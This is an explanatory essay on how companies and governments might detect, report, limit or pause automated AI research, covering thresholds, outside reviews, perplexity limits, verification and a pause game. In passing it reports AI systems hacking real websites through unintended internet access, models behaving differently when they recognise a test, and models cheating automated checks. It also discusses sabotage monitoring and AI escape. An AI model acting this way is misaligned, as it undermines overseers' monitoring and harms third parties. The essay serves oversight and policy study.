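### Tests that are too easy and evidence that comes late

A capability test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails. If the model passes everything, the test gives only a lower bound on its abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended task. That conclusion required much more judgment than a test score does.

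Writing harder tests helps only for a while. Skilled people need time to design and try out each one, and the next model may pass it within months. Companies then have to rely on surveys, trends and forecasts, which leave more room for wishful thinking.

The speedup may also be gradual, without any single model causing an obvious jump. Anthropic's threshold for the overall pace of progress handles this better than a threshold based only on whether AI can replace a researcher. But test scores reflect a faster pace only after the research has produced a model, so the evidence always lags behind the research. In its November filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

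Anthropic counts an acceleration that it expects as well as one it has observed, which is a sensible way to gain time. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and the material Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment included its forecasts for future models.

### Models that stay inside the company

A check before public release can miss the models that matter most for AI research. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system it intended only for internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal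 work or considered it too capable to release.

Anthropic reviews models before internal use and includes unreleased ones in its risk reports, which offers some protection against an acceleration that outsiders can't see. Outsiders have also started to examine internal systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

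Internal monitoring can fail for a long time before anyone notices. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic test in which AI systems had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after a security failure at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. It also disclosed that a filter against misuse for chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of risk reports, but now considers them worthwhile because Anthropic chose to publish these failures. However, Anthropic's internal review is weak evidence that nothing else has gone wrong, since it missed the 141,006 cases the first time.

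### Companies as their own judges

In each of the three frameworks, the company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. Outside reviewers can challenge that decision, but the company controls much of what they see.

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

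The terms have improved. In its review of the February report, METR said it wanted companies to be able to remove only sensitive information, not to have a general veto. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. This should make it much harder to overlook a problem, though reviewers who depend on a company's permission still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not need that permission, but it had not requested an outside review of the August report.

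A company that judges its own models can also change the thresholds it judges them against. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to reword a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. If so, the thresholds matter less than the judgment of the people in charge, even though they were set in advance to reduce reliance on that judgment.

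### What competition does to a promise to stop

Toner and colleagues expect companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences, because their rivals will do the same. A company that halts alone bears all the losses from halting, and the only result may be that a less careful company takes the lead. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections.

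Amodei answers that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says rivals become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have done this. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

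This account is plausible for measures such as publishing a risk report, where the burden is small compared with the goodwill it brings. It is less convincing for a halt, because rivals benefit most from a company's halt if they don't halt too.

### Telling routine automation from self-improvement

A threshold for AI research also needs a definition of recursive self-improvement. If any use of AI to improve AI counts, every leading company crossed the threshold years ago. A definition limited to full automation may trigger the warning too late.

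The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on this problem. Its first paper, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, proposes to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which configurations need stronger safeguards. The word "configurations" shifts some of the attention from the model to how a company uses it.

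A capability test would give the same result for two companies that use the same model for research, even if people have far more opportunities to stop a mistake at one than at the other. Agents at the first company might write code and run small experiments, while a person chooses the goals and approves every large training run. Agents at the second might choose the goals, train the successor and put it to work on the next model.

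An inspector could check part of this difference from records of who approved each training run, without measuring the model's abilities. The records would be less useful if approvals had become a formality, as they might for an employee who has to approve hundreds of changes a day.

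## Reporting rules, speed limits and pauses

A company can rewrite its own thresholds, and outsiders see only what it lets them see. Governments could go further by requiring companies to report on their research, limiting how quickly they build more capable models, or making them stop. Stronger measures do more harm if they turn out to be unnecessary, and they require inspectors to detect more.

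Chan and colleagues want governments to collect much more information now and to have stronger measures ready, but they do not call for an immediate pause.

### What companies would report

Much of the evidence about automated AI research exists only inside the companies doing it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring these companies to report it in a standard form to officials and outside auditors.

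| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely is an intelligence explosion? | How they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how far compute, data, unautomated tasks and long training runs hold up progress |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that come from AI, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient |
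| Can people still oversee the research? | How they decide to give AI systems wider internal use, where those systems take part in high-stakes decisions, who oversees them, and what incidents have occurred |

The spending figures would help economists estimate the returns to research effort, which they now have to infer largely from counts of published papers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. It could also widen the gap if agents produce more work than people can review.

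Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a week to a company's code, 5% of the changes have serious defects, and people review every change. A year later, agents make 10,000 changes a week, only 2% have serious defects, and people have time to review 2,000. The agents have become more reliable, but they now make 200 defective changes a week instead of 50, and about 160 of those go unreviewed. Someone who saw only the defect rate would think the situation had improved. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together.

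One proposed test measures a company's monitoring directly. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant hidden flaws in a sealed copy of its research environment, then counts how many attempts the monitoring catches. This does not measure how often AI systems would attempt sabotage without instructions. Other tests try to measure that, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so the results may be too reassuring.

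Other measures, such as the number of researchers or the share of research spending that goes on compute, take little more than bookkeeping to collect but are harder to interpret. Spending on compute might rise because AI is replacing researchers, or only because the company is training a larger model.

Companies may refuse to publish figures that would help their competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's pace in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them for this reason. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider four measures promising for this:

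- how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions
- incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research
- how companies divide their compute among activities
- compute's share of research spending.

In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily began to publish some similar figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. But Chan and colleagues find that voluntary reporting across the industry is incomplete and uneven, and a company can stop reporting whenever the figures become embarrassing.

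Reports also depend on good data, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might require independent testing of AI systems before companies use them internally, or might place auditors inside some companies. One example they draw on is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. Unlike Anthropic's embedded evaluators, inspectors with a legal right of entry would not need a company's invitation.

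### Gaps in the existing rules

Three sets of rules already apply to the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which mostly applies to models on the European market.

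Chan and colleagues consider these rules insufficient for automated AI research because each either does not adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or does not specify which indicators the company must report. For example, a company could send California a summary of its risk assessment without saying how much of its research is now done by AI.

Another weakness, identified by Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, is that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor could call this research on the successor, although the model is already doing a job. Kwon and Casper argue that the public should care about such uses even if every released model is safe, because these uses determine which models the company can release later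 and how soon.

### Limits on how capable models become

A speed limit would let development continue, but only at a pace people can keep up with. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Limiting capability increases requires an agreed measure of capability.

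In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers share limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

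In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) says he thinks this amounts to no limits at all. His worry is fair if the companies can move each limit when they reach it. It would be less serious if an independent body set the limits and judged the safeguards.

Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity as the measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, had proposed it earlier that month.

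### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. Testers look up the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. They multiply these probabilities together and adjust for the length of the text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

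Suppose a test text has four fragments, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model might give probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4. A perfect model would give every fragment a probability of 1, for a perplexity of 1.

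Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss because it describes the model after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy, and that improvements in loss have come with better reasoning, mathematics and computer security skills.

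Loss also has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits. A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but the improvement in pretraining would still lower the model's loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing.

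OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

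That change shows why the conditions attached to a limit matter more than the spacing between limits. Suppose developers agreed to stop and demonstrate their safeguards each time log-perplexity fell by 0.05. OpenAI would have reached a new limit about every 27 months at the old pace and about every four months at the new one. The limits would slow it down only if it had to wait at them until its safeguards were good enough.

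### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argues that loss, though an excellent research tool, has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Anthropic's models were gaining roughly 1.5 points a month on a similar index in mid-2026, and even at that pace, a 22-point gain would take more than a year.

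A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. For example, a model that learns from automatically checked attempts can learn to cheat on the checks. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

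An auditor would spot this at once, but a company could use a milder version of the trick. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test text, and a good model would give it a probability of one half. If the company trained the model to give it one in a million instead, log-perplexity would rise by about 0.13. That would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, and the model would lose hardly any ability.

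Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Some cases would be hard to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to change how it splits text into fragments, or to train a model to predict several fragments at once, and either change could affect the comparison.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what they call an overhang. If companies aren't allowed to train better models but keep discovering better algorithms, they build up a stock of unused progress. Someone could steal it, or a company could break the agreement and quickly catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit progress in algorithms too.

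Larsen and colleagues still think the perplexity limit would be better than nothing. It would gain some time, and the companies could amend it as they found loopholes. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. But they also think further post-training alone might plausibly turn today's models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then help build smarter AI despite the limit. If they are right, the limit alone would not stop the feedback loop it is meant to slow.

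A limit could instead apply directly to recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Such a limit would also cover reinforcement learning and new algorithms, but regulators would need a workable definition of the term "recursive self-improvement".

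### Proposals for a pause

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so.

To enforce such a ban, regulators would have to forbid something that comes before a superintelligence appears, such as training runs above a certain size or AI research without enough human involvement. Signatories who share the aim might disagree about which of these to forbid.

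In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause immediately by itself, but Anthropic expects this would mainly change which company leads.

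It may be especially hard to agree on what should end a pause. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group that took up a similar question at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit (Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). The group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. Another was to make sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

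Conitzer thinks the participants disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs its own factories and robots, or AI whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Better computer security would help a lot in the first case but very little in the last.

The AI Futures Project published a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it on how to verify agreements on the pace of AI progress and how countries might deter one another from scaling up automated AI research.

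### What inspectors would have to detect

An agreement to pause is worth little if a party can secretly continue. Anthropic says that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company could take the lead by continuing while the others stopped, so it would have a strong incentive to cheat.

Training runs are still the easiest part to detect. Other kinds of progress leave fewer traces.

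| Activity | What it requires | Where inspectors might find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model from scratch | Very many chips working together for weeks or months | Chip purchases, electricity use and data centre records |
| Further training of an existing model | Fewer chips and a model the company already has | Records of individual computing jobs |
| Research by AI agents | Chips that could equally serve customers | The agents' instructions and output |
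| Inventing a better algorithm | Often only small experiments | Code, research notes and interviews with staff |

A company could easily hide research by AI agents among its ordinary work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to run about 20 million AI researchers as good as human experts. An inspector who correctly accounted for 99% of the company's computing could still miss 200,000 of them, a workforce far larger than any AI company employs today. Even at the low end of the estimate, the missing 1% could run 20,000 researchers, which would still be a very large secret project.

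New algorithms are even harder to control. A description of one may fit on a few pages, and an employee can remember the main idea. If the idea makes training more efficient, it also makes later training runs easier to hide, because inspectors have to find a smaller group of chips. Suppose a forbidden model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and secret research keeps doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, the recent rate in Chan and colleagues' example. After a year, it would take about 16,000 chips to train the same model, and after two years about 2,500.

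Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them. They suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures for stopping particular research jobs in an emergency. Governments could also require some AI research systems to run only on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for a system to escape or for anyone to copy its weights.

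Other technologies offer some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the removal of a whole class of missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But Anthropic notes that such verification systems, and the trust behind them, took decades to build, and it does not expect to have that long.

### A game between two developers

Whether a pause could hold also depends on what each party would gain by breaking it. Conitzer analyses this as a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each self-improvement process also causes an expected damage of r, which harms both parties equally. Here r measures risk, not the returns to research effort.

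The table shows what one party, A, receives in each case. B's position is the same with the roles reversed.

| Risk | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| r = 0.75, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Both start and both lose |
| r = 1.5, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Neither starts |
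| r = 1.5, risks do not add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Both start, or neither does |

When r is 0.75 and the risks add up, A does better by starting, whether or not B does. If B starts, A loses 0.5 instead of 0.75, and if B does not, A gains 0.25 instead of nothing. B reasons in the same way, so both start and end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. In Conitzer's model, it occurs only when r is between 0.5 and 1. Both parties benefit from going ahead when r is below 0.5, and starting harms even the party that does it when r is above 1.

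The last row assumes that two processes are no more dangerous than one. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. If B starts, A prefers to start too, because it faces the full risk anyway and can at least gain the benefit. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one neighbour's candles are enough to burn the whole house down. If the neighbours expect each other to light candles, both will, although neither would if they lived there alone. Conitzer suggests they might do this out of habit, because they have always used small, harmless candles. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

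Reliable verification could be enough in the flammable house situation, because each party wants to hold back once it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties, because a party still gains by cheating even when it knows that the other has stopped. Anthropic describes a strong incentive to cheat, which makes the situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

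Conitzer thinks the truth about the risks probably lies between the two extremes. If r is 1.5, both parties can still end up starting as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds as much risk as the first.

The game leaves out a lot, including differences between the parties and the chance to change course later. Each party also acts on its own estimate of r, which may be wrong. A party that believes r is 0.25 will start in either version of the game, even if the true value is 1.5. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change what the parties do, even without a treaty. Conitzer doubts that anyone yet understands the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe.

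### The case against stronger rules

Reporting rules would barely delay medical treatments and other benefits of AI. A pause on new models would delay them more, but people could still use existing models, which Anthropic expects to bring major changes even if they never improve. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also direct AI towards neglected diseases with prizes, tax incentives or access to compute. But existing models and incentives would not replace a cure that only a more capable system could find, so the loss from a pause would grow the longer it lasted.

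Governments could also abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one. Confidential reporting has a similar danger, because officials would learn a great deal about the most powerful systems while the public learned little. Chan and colleagues propose some general protections, such as requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses. Applying the same fixed criteria to every company and providing a right to challenge decisions in court would address favouritism more directly.

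A pause could also help the least careful developers. Suppose the leading companies stopped for a year and a rival four months behind them did not. If the rival kept up its pace, it would catch up in four months and be eight months ahead by the end of the year. It might slow down without the leaders' published work and models to learn from, but it would still end the year in front. This is a strong argument against a pause by only a few companies. It is weaker against a verified agreement that includes the rival, and it hardly applies to reporting rules.

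Rivalry between countries makes such an agreement harder to reach. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early warning signs and running war games. They also want countries to say whether and how they would try to deter others from scaling up automated AI research. Clear warnings could prevent a misunderstanding, though a threat could push a rival to work faster or in secret.

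The US government is an obstacle to the stronger proposals. In early November 2026 President Donald Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so an international pause could hardly work without the US government's support. States such as California can still require reports from these companies, which can also agree on limits among themselves, but neither the states nor the companies can inspect data centres in China.
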